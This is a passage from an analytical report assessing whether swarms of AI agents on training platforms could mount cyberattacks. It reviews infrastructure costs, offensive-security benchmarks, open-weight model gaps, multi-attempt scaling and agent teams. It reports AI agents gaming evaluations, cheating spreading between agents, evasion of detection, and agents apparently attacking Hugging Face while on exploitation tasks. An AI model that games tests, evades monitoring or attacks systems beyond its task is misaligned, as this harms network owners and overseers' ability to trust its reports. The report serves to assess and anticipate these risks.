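Most parts of a training platform are easy to find elsewhere, which counts against step 5. Yan and colleagues list E2B, Modal and Daytona among the companies that provide sandboxes as a service. They also compare Amazon's platform with three other systems for running sandboxes: agent-sandbox, OpenSandbox and CubeSandbox. Free programs such as OpenCode can already turn a downloaded model into a coding agent. With these and Moonshot AI's AgentENV, an attacker could assemble something like a small training platform.

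*The Ten-Millisecond Agent* (Huici, 2026), by the head of the cloud company Unikraft, claims that one ordinary server can hold hundreds of thousands of agent sandboxes. This vendor's figure counts sandboxes that are asleep and use no processor time or memory. A server could not run that many at once, so the figure is not comparable with the 2,400 per machine reported for DeepSeek's DSec. It does suggest that sandboxes are becoming a cheap commodity.

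Commercial sandboxes also provide some network access because, as Huici puts it, an agent "still has to reach the outside world". Unikraft places a filter between each agent and the network. The filter holds the customer's passwords and blocks connections to destinations not on its list. It mainly protects customers from their own agents, rather than protecting strangers from a dishonest customer.

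The 2026 study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents adds a more important point, which is how little infrastructure a serious operation might need. The researchers expect a first working system to need four things:

- tens to hundreds of NVIDIA H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, or the equivalent
- software that runs the model on those chips
- tens to hundreds of virtual machines for the agents, on the assumption that each agent doing one person's work needs one
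- a network of relay machines to hide where the traffic comes from

A single DSec server can hold more sandboxes than that. The estimate is a forecast for a system that did not yet exist, and it assumes a model with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, while V4.1-Flash has 552 billion. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the number of virtual machines is still in the hundreds or thousands, far below DSec's peak. The AI chips are the expensive part of the researchers' list, as in the cost example.

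Chips are available from many sources too. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 companies renting out V4.1-Flash in October. An attacker can also run an open-weight model privately. NVIDIA describes ready-made set-ups for DeepSeek's older V4 models, some of which run across more than 100 chips.

Criminals can steal the capacity instead. The researchers consider stolen cloud accounts one of the most practical sources, and note that thieves already use them to mine cryptocurrency and run AI models at the victim's expense. But a sudden jump in usage attracts attention, and the provider can close the account. The researchers are less sure about large networks of hijacked home computers, because the machines differ and the connections between them are slow.

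In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype of self-spreading malware that runs an open-weight model on the machines it has hijacked, so it does not depend on an AI company that could cut it off. It worked on an isolated laboratory network of 33 machines. The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

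### What states and AI developers have that others lack

The main reply to this objection is that substitutes may be enough for a hundred agents but not for 100,000. States and large AI developers can control both the sandboxes and the inference themselves, but very few others can.

Rented inference comes with limits. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a maximum of 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4-Flash, the model that V4.1-Flash replaced, and 500 for the larger V4-Pro. If 100,000 agents all called the model at once, they would make 40 times as many requests as the higher limit allows. The supplier can also see how much a customer uses and cut off access. Researchers who studied autonomous attack agents call such access a single point of failure and think a lasting operation would need at least some chips of its own.

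Money is also a limit. The same researchers distinguish between state-backed groups that can spend up to $10 million a year on one operation and the most capable states, which can spend up to $1 billion. At the prices above, $10 million would run 100,000 agents for about 17 days with V4.1-Flash, or just under four hours with Claude Fable 5.2. $1 billion would run the Claude agents for about 16 days. A criminal group could perhaps afford a few hours with the cheap model, but very few organisations could afford a long campaign with the best models.

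This reply is somewhat persuasive for inference, but much less so for the sandboxes. A developer that owns thousands of AI chips could use them for an attack with or without a training platform, because it could rent the other computers. The platform would save its engineers some work but hardly change what the developer could do, so for owner misuse, step 5 depends mostly on who owns the chips.

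The advantage may also shrink. The researchers cite estimates that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. They also say that 6 to 12 months after the best models appear, models that match them can run on a single gaming graphics card. They expect that if the first capable attack agents need very large models, only leading state groups and intelligence agencies will be able to run them. If 50 to 200 H100 chips are enough, crime syndicates could run them too.

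Agents that attack without instructions depend on their owner for inference, so stopping the training job also stops them unless they have already copied a model to other machines or found another source of inference. In a 2025 evaluation, agents could operate cloud companies' controls but failed every identity check. Models have improved since then, and an agent that hijacked an existing account could avoid these checks.

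An outsider who breaks into a platform would gain much more from the AI chips than from the sandboxes. For 100,000 agents, using the sandboxes alone would save the intruder about $420 an hour at the assumed rent, while using the chips for inference would save about $24,000 an hour.

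## How well single AI agents can attack networks

Step 3 of the argument is that agents are skilled enough to break into real networks that people run and defend. Published tests support this for small, poorly defended networks and for some up-to-date software. There is much less evidence for networks with competent defenders, because few tests have included them.

### The stages of an intrusion

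An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for reachable machines and works out what software they run. The attacker then needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone do things the program should prevent). The first machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, such as a customer database, so the attacker tries to gain more control over that machine (privilege escalation) and to get into others (lateral movement) until they reach one that does. The attacker also has to finish before anyone notices and responds.

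To attack a program through a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is an input that uses the flaw to do something useful to the attacker, ideally making the program run commands the attacker chooses. A malformed file that triggers the flaw may only crash the program.

Researchers test these skills in three main ways. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately weakened system. In an exploitation test, the agent gets a real flaw and has to produce a working exploit for it. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the agent has to complete a whole chain of attack steps.

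The puzzles are no longer hard enough to distinguish between the best models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its puzzles from beginner to expert, which means roughly ten years of experience. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model also solved the six longest tasks in the collection on every attempt, though each would take a person eight hours or more.

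Attacks that take many steps are harder than single tasks because errors accumulate. If an attack had 32 independent steps and an agent got each one right 95% of the time but could not retry, it would finish only 19% of its attacks. Real agents can retry, but they first have to notice that something went wrong. *CyScenarioBench* describes a test built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. It notes that models often do well on single tasks but then fail to put them in order or to repair their own mistakes.

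### Attacks on a whole simulated network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts inside the network. Each model normally gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. An agent working at the rate in the earlier cost example would reach that limit in just under five hours.

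In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect attacks by AI agents, call these results a sign of what is to come. But they repeat AISI's warning that the simulated network was small and weakly defended.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that reached the end |
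|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Strongest US models by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview, which kept the same name, completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one. It also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview to people having judged an older version.

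The August figures come from a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then, four publicly released closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had finished "The Last Ones" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after those tests. It succeeded 59% of the time on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 9 of the 10 at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The 59% is not comparable with the 7 out of 10 on AISI's range because the scenarios differ, but it suggests that long attacks are becoming routine for the best models.

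### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

A range can contain fairly easy weaknesses, so an agent's results on one don't show whether it could break into well-built software. Two tests published in May 2026 measure this more directly.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, collected 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, including widely used video and encryption software, and 193 are in the kernel of the Linux operating system. The other 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript code in Google's Chrome browser. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the developers' fix. It then has two hours to build an exploit that reads a secret it should have no way to reach. (OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym tasks when they began the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.)

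Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, or 13%. GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and none of the other four models exploited more than 15. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable, so a perfect score is probably impossible. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit when failures are included.

These figures count only exploits that used the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, so in many cases they used a different flaw. Usually the agent came across a more powerful flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. An attacker would count all of these as successes, so the stricter score underestimates what the agents could do to that software.

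The main results come from programs with their standard defences switched off. One such defence places a program's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an exploit cannot jump to a known location. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with these defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The defences, which long predate AI agents, stopped most of the attacks but far from all.

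In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) instead left V8's defences on. Both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd. They chose 41 V8 flaws and gave the agent the fix for each one, but no input that triggers the flaw. An attacker is in much the same position when a company has published an update that many users haven't yet installed.

Instead of recording only success or failure, ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 abilities, arranged in five levels:

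1. The agent's input reaches the faulty code.
2. The input triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. The agent can read or change data inside the restricted area of memory that V8 reserves for web code.
4. It can read or change memory outside that area.
5. It controls what the program does next and can run its own code.

Software checks each ability with values that change on every run, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. Each model had three tries per flaw, with up to 300 turns per try. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool.

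The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code almost every time, and most could trigger some of the flaws, but almost none of the models got out of the restricted memory area. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only other model to do this, on one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's agent software instead of the researchers' standard set-up.

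Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each. It made three attempts at each of 41 flaws and exploited 18 of them, at a cost of around $1,400 per exploited flaw. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, which gives some idea of what the work is worth when people do it.

By August, the strongest models averaged 20 of 41 on this test. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for security work and attributes any security skill it has to general improvement. If that is right, a developer that trains agents only to write better software may still end up with agents that can attack software. This possibility matters most for the unprompted route.

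### Finding flaws in current software

Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives the agent a real, current product and a goal, such as running code on it. Unlike the previous two tests, it does not give the agent the location of a flaw, and the product has no planted weakness or known path to success. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

In the process, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. One affected the latest release of a widely used database system and let anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server run commands on it and read its data. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's outer sandbox for that task, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser. The same caution applies to ExploitBench, which tests Chrome's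 V8 engine rather than the whole browser.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI has given a model that rating. By OpenAI's definition, a model with this rating and suitable tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. Irregular is a little more cautious. It considers the model a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. The two assessments are compatible because a well-protected system may not be fully hardened. For step 3, the database flaw is probably more important evidence, because it shows that an agent could get into some current servers without a stolen password or a careless owner.

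### What more computing power buys

An agent's score depends on how many tokens it may use. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that performance on AISI's cyber range was still rising when the agents reached the 100-million-token limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measured the effect on puzzles. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

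success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the tokens raises the success rate by about b. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Each of the 4.6 doublings in between would add about 5 percentage points, and going from 30% to 35% would take another 50 million tokens. The relationship cannot hold indefinitely, because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

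Agents cannot complete some tasks on a small token budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost $10 on average and at most $60. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

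Older models gain less from extra time. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit on ExploitGym to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits when the time ran out. An attacker with a weak model therefore can't make up the difference just by running it longer.

More time also stops helping once an agent has made a fatal mistake or gone down a dead end. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard puzzles, this falls at first as the token limit rises, then climbs. Once it starts to climb, it can make more sense to start another agent than to raise the limit further.

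AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by seeing whether an exploit runs. A long spying operation gives less reliable feedback, so extra computing power may help less there. These results don't require a large number of sandboxes, because the extra tokens are used for inference, which one agent can do with a few machines.

### How far behind open-weight models are

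A leading AI company can run its best model on its own platform. An outsider has to get past the safeguards on a closed model, steal one, or use an open-weight model, so the quality of open-weight models limits what many outsiders could do.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model it tested. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on puzzles, but only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on the ranges. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

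Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, did better. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", close to Opus 4.6's 16, which would put it about five months behind. It also completed the range once in ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

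It was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on about half the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 handled long attack scenarios better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of them, but neither model fully solved a FrontierCyber challenge. An outsider using an open-weight model could therefore expect some success against neglected networks with known weaknesses, but very little against well-maintained software.

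Lower prices partly compensate for this. At the developers' listed prices, a full attempt at AISI's range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help when failures are random. They help much less when a model always gets stuck at the same step, and V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-tier model from 2025.

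The gap of four to seven months may also widen. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro caught up with models from before the large jump in April 2026, and AISI does not assume that open-weight developers will repeat that jump as quickly.

### Defenders, alarms and unfamiliar systems

"The Last Ones" has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a path to the end. On a real network, an agent may spend hours on machines that lead nowhere, and every failed login gives the owner another chance to notice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests need active defenders for this reason, and AISI said in April that it planned to add them.

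Tests on older flaws may partly measure memory, because models may have read about those flaws during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reports that the model scored 100% on one exploitation benchmark but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The newer tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so memory may not explain the whole drop. FrontierCyber has less of this problem because its targets are current products, though some of its challenges still allow known flaws.

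AISI also found agents cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score does not always mean that an agent had the skill being tested. Wang and colleagues address this by having two other AI agents review most of the successful attempts, with people settling disagreements. Other features of the tests lower scores. ExploitGym allows one attempt per flaw and provides no specialist tools, and some models refused some tasks.

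Few published results involve detection, and they are not very reassuring. AISI let several models look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its own systems, with the same defences. A basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. The test involved only one product, and no human defenders were trying to stop the agents, but many small organisations have little more protection than this.

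Irregular separately tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though the newer model did more than twice as well on real products and on long attack scenarios. The whole suite has only 22 tasks, so only a few of them measure evasion. If the pattern holds, agents' ability to break in is improving faster than their ability to hide. Weak evasion would limit a state that wanted to spy on a ministry for months, but not an agent that needs only a few minutes on somebody else's server to copy the answers to its task.

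## What large numbers of agents add

Extra agents can help an attacker by reaching more targets, by making more attempts on one target, or by dividing a job and sharing what they find, as a swarm does. The first two need no contact between agents, so they suit a training platform, which already runs its agents separately. Step 4, the claim that large numbers add harm, rests mainly on these two effects. Researchers have tested only small teams of hacking agents, with mixed results.

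### More targets

Suppose an attacker sends one agent against each of N networks, and each agent has a probability p of breaking in. On average, the attacker gets

expected breaches = N × p

If agents attack 100,000 networks with a 1% chance of success at each, they would be expected to breach about 1,000. The agents don't have to cooperate or be especially skilled. Human groups can't work this way because, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues note, they can manage only so many intrusions at once and have to choose their targets.

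Fewer agents could work through the same list, so adding agents only makes the work faster. If each network took just under five hours, as a full attempt at AISI's cyber range does, 100,000 agents would finish the list in an afternoon, while 100 agents would need about six and a half months. At the rates in the earlier cost example, inference with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would cost about $113,000 in both cases.

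Speed matters most just after a software maker announces a flaw. According to figures cited in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), attackers often start using a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. An attacker with 100 agents would reach most of the systems on the list after many owners had updated their software.

The number of breaches stops growing when the easy targets run out. If agents can break into only 1,000 of the 100,000 networks, the average success rate is still 1%, but attacking the rest again would produce no new breaches.

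A traditional worm does the same thing on every machine, so defenders can stop all its copies with a single update or detection rule. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be harder to stop, because each one can change its method when something fails. This advantage is probably smaller if all the agents run the same model, since they may try similar things in a similar order.

### More attempts on one target

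An attacker who wants one particular network can send many agents against it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a very weak agent looks dangerous by this formula. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of getting in is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000.

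Copies of one model fall short of this because they share blind spots. If a model doesn't understand some kind of flaw, its thousandth copy doesn't understand it either. Suppose that half of all targets are beyond the model, and that each attempt on the other half succeeds 0.2% of the time. The average is still 0.1%, but the results are quite different:

| Attempts per target | All targets at 0.1% | Half at 0.2%, half at zero |
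|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 50% |

No number of attempts can raise the average in the last column above 50%.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general version of this result. Whenever a model's chance of success differs from problem to problem, the formula overestimates the average share of problems solved. Extra attempts add successes on easy problems, where one is enough, while the hard ones stay unsolved. As n grows, the share of problems solved approaches the share that the model has any chance of solving.

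Progress towards that limit can also be slow. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates vary smoothly between problems, with many close to zero, the share still unsolved after n attempts may shrink in proportion to n^(−α), where α depends on how many problems are very hard. With α = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the number of targets not yet breached.

For a single target, the formula can still be about right. Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at the same problem were almost independent of each other, so more attempts raise the odds of success if the model has any chance at all. But the attacker doesn't know whether it does. In the example above, after 1,000 failures on one target, there is an 88% chance that the model can't succeed against it. If any victim will do, it then usually makes more sense to attack another target.

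*CWE-bench* (2026) shows the same pattern in real models, although its 250 tasks involve repairing security flaws rather than exploiting them. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks every time, 68 never, and only 44 on some attempts but not others. Retries helped DeepSeek V4.1-Flash more. It did worse than Astra on a typical single attempt, but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with Astra's 72.8%.

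A mix of models can solve tasks that a single model misses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the CWE-bench tasks at least once, the most of any single model. Together, Claude, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder solved 226. Some of that gain may come from having 12 attempts per task instead of four, but Claude solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. An attacker may therefore gain more from using three different models than from running thousands of extra copies of one.

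However, in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 28 systems and found a type of failure that hardly depended on the model. Agents could not judge how difficult a task was while working on it. When they built an agent that estimated difficulty and planned accordingly, it took over four of the five machines on a practice network, compared with two for earlier systems. The improvement came from better planning software and needed no increase in scale.

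### Teams of hacking agents

Researchers began building teams of hacking agents in 2024, when a single agent was quite weak. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws when given a description of each, but only 7% without one. Later projects used teams to look for unknown flaws, or separated planning from carrying out the attack. Models have improved so much since then that those early results are weak evidence of what a team adds today.

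In one of the cleaner recent comparisons, Bouchari and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 30 web hacking puzzles in three set-ups. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, another agent judged each step before the first agent could take it. The third also had a planner that explored the website and wrote a plan of attack. Each set-up had three tries at every puzzle, or 90 runs per set-up.

| Set-up | Puzzles solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost | Average time |
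|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With an evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| With a planner and an evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |

The teams were more reliable and cheaper, but they solved no more puzzles than the single agent. Claude Code, a general coding agent running a different model, also solved 19 and struggled with the same kinds of puzzle. Using an older model made a much bigger difference. A single agent running GPT-4.1 solved only nine.

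*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source hacking systems on the same challenges, all running the same model. More than 15 researchers spent four months checking over 1,500 logs. On easy and medium tasks, three single-agent systems ranked in the top six. Two ordinary coding agents with simple instructions beat most of the specialised systems. On hard tasks, the only advantage of multi-agent systems was that they used fewer tokens per call to the model, because each agent had to track only its own part of the job.

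The most favourable result for teams of agents comes from *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The team has five roles: collecting evidence, forming theories about the weakness, choosing a plan, carrying it out, and checking the results. Only the checker can add findings to the team's permanent store of knowledge. Qi and colleagues compared the team with a single agent on 25 puzzles, using four models and giving both the same budget and tools. The team succeeded more often with every model, and its advantage was largest on puzzles that required several linked steps.

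Qi and colleagues took their puzzles from a 2021 competition, so the models may have seen some solutions during training, although that would help the single agent too. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from having several agents. A single agent could presumably also use a store of checked findings, and Peng and colleagues identify memory management as a key factor in hacking systems' performance.

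*SwarmLeak* (2026) had a similar problem when comparing four coordinated attackers with one. The attackers shared a budget of 200,000 tokens and tried to get private information out of other AI agents. Adding attackers also added new personas, so the experiment could not separate the effect of coordination from that of variety. The conversation history also counted against the budget every time the software resent it, and a different way of counting might have changed the result.

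### When teamwork helps

The largest controlled comparison did not focus on hacking, but it helps explain the mixed results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams of up to four the same total computing budget. Averaged over everything, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied a great deal by task:

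| Task | Single agent's average score | Team's average score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% to 51.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks, some on security | 34.4% | 27.8% to 35.0% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% working separately | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used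 much of its budget on messages.

In an intrusion, several agents can scan different machines or read different sections of a program's code at the same time. Moving from one machine to the next is more like the Minecraft task, because agents can't use a password until one of them has found it. Teams of agents will therefore probably help more with reconnaissance and finding flaws than with the later stages of an attack.

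Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra would gain little from working in a team on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, where it already succeeds 59% of the time. It would gain more on FrontierCyber's current products, where it solved 38% of the challenges. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the formula that produced it explains just over a third of the variation in results and the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

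Agents can benefit from each other's work without being organized as a team. When RAND tested how much agents help novices, one model used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. If a target's owner only partly cleans up an intrusion, the next one may therefore take less time and money.

Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* is more optimistic, arguing from a live test of a system called ARTEMIS that better software around the model can solve many of the problems agents have with complex tasks. This is plausible, given how much the planning software helped in Deng and colleagues' tests, but it supports organising agents better rather than using thousands of them. None of these experiments compared ten hacking agents with a thousand.

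### The largest peaceful swarm

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger swarm, of about 10,000 agents, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

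OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its swarm of agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. From time to time, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The winning group found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

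The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. They averaged one message for every 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, so they did most of the work between messages. The whole project, including other mathematical problems, used about 300 billion output tokens. Willison (2026), a software developer, calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

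This shows that 10,000 agents can work towards a common goal for days without live internet access, but not how much they add over 100 agents. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and switched them to a better-trained version of the model during the project. OpenAI reports no attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem by a smaller group with the same help. The agents also built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

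### Whether intrusion resembles mathematics

A large swarm of agents is only useful if something can pick out the right answer from thousands of wrong ones. The proof checker Lean does this for mathematics. Without a checker, a common approach is to take the most common answer across all attempts. Bay and Yearick show that when a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

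Many steps of an intrusion have no such checker. Eight of the 13 hacking systems that Peng and colleagues tested reported at least one flag that wasn't real. Some mistook a random-looking piece of text for the flag and stopped working. On a real network, such an agent might wrongly report that it had found the right document and stop searching.

Failed attempts also hurt an attacker more on a real network, because a failed login can warn the owner, who can then change the passwords or disconnect the machine. In mathematics, a mathematician can ignore failed proofs, and the problem stays the same however many agents try it.

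Searching for flaws in software that the attacker can download is the closest match to mathematics. Agents can attack their own copies thousands of times without anyone noticing, and running an exploit shows whether it works. A training platform's sandboxes would probably help an attacker most with this search, because each agent needs a separate copy that it can crash and restart. The search also needs no outbound access, so blocking internet traffic would not prevent it. The attacker could later attack outside networks from a few rented machines.

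### How cheating spreads between agents

Contact between agents also matters for the risk of unprompted attacks, because a model that behaves well when tested alone may behave differently when it can see what other agents are doing.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

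When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat was usually enough to cause this increase. For GPT-4.1, for example, it raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When the team instructions omitted it, only 4 of 68 team members cheated.

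Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Agents seem to have treated acceptance of a cheat as a kind of permission, which they often mentioned in their written reasoning, and to have learned a working method from the code.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network had instructions to cheat every time. After the first round in which the cheat was visible, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When some honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents cheating reached only 12%.

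Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This may not hold for every version or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a new problem. But in a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the next task, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

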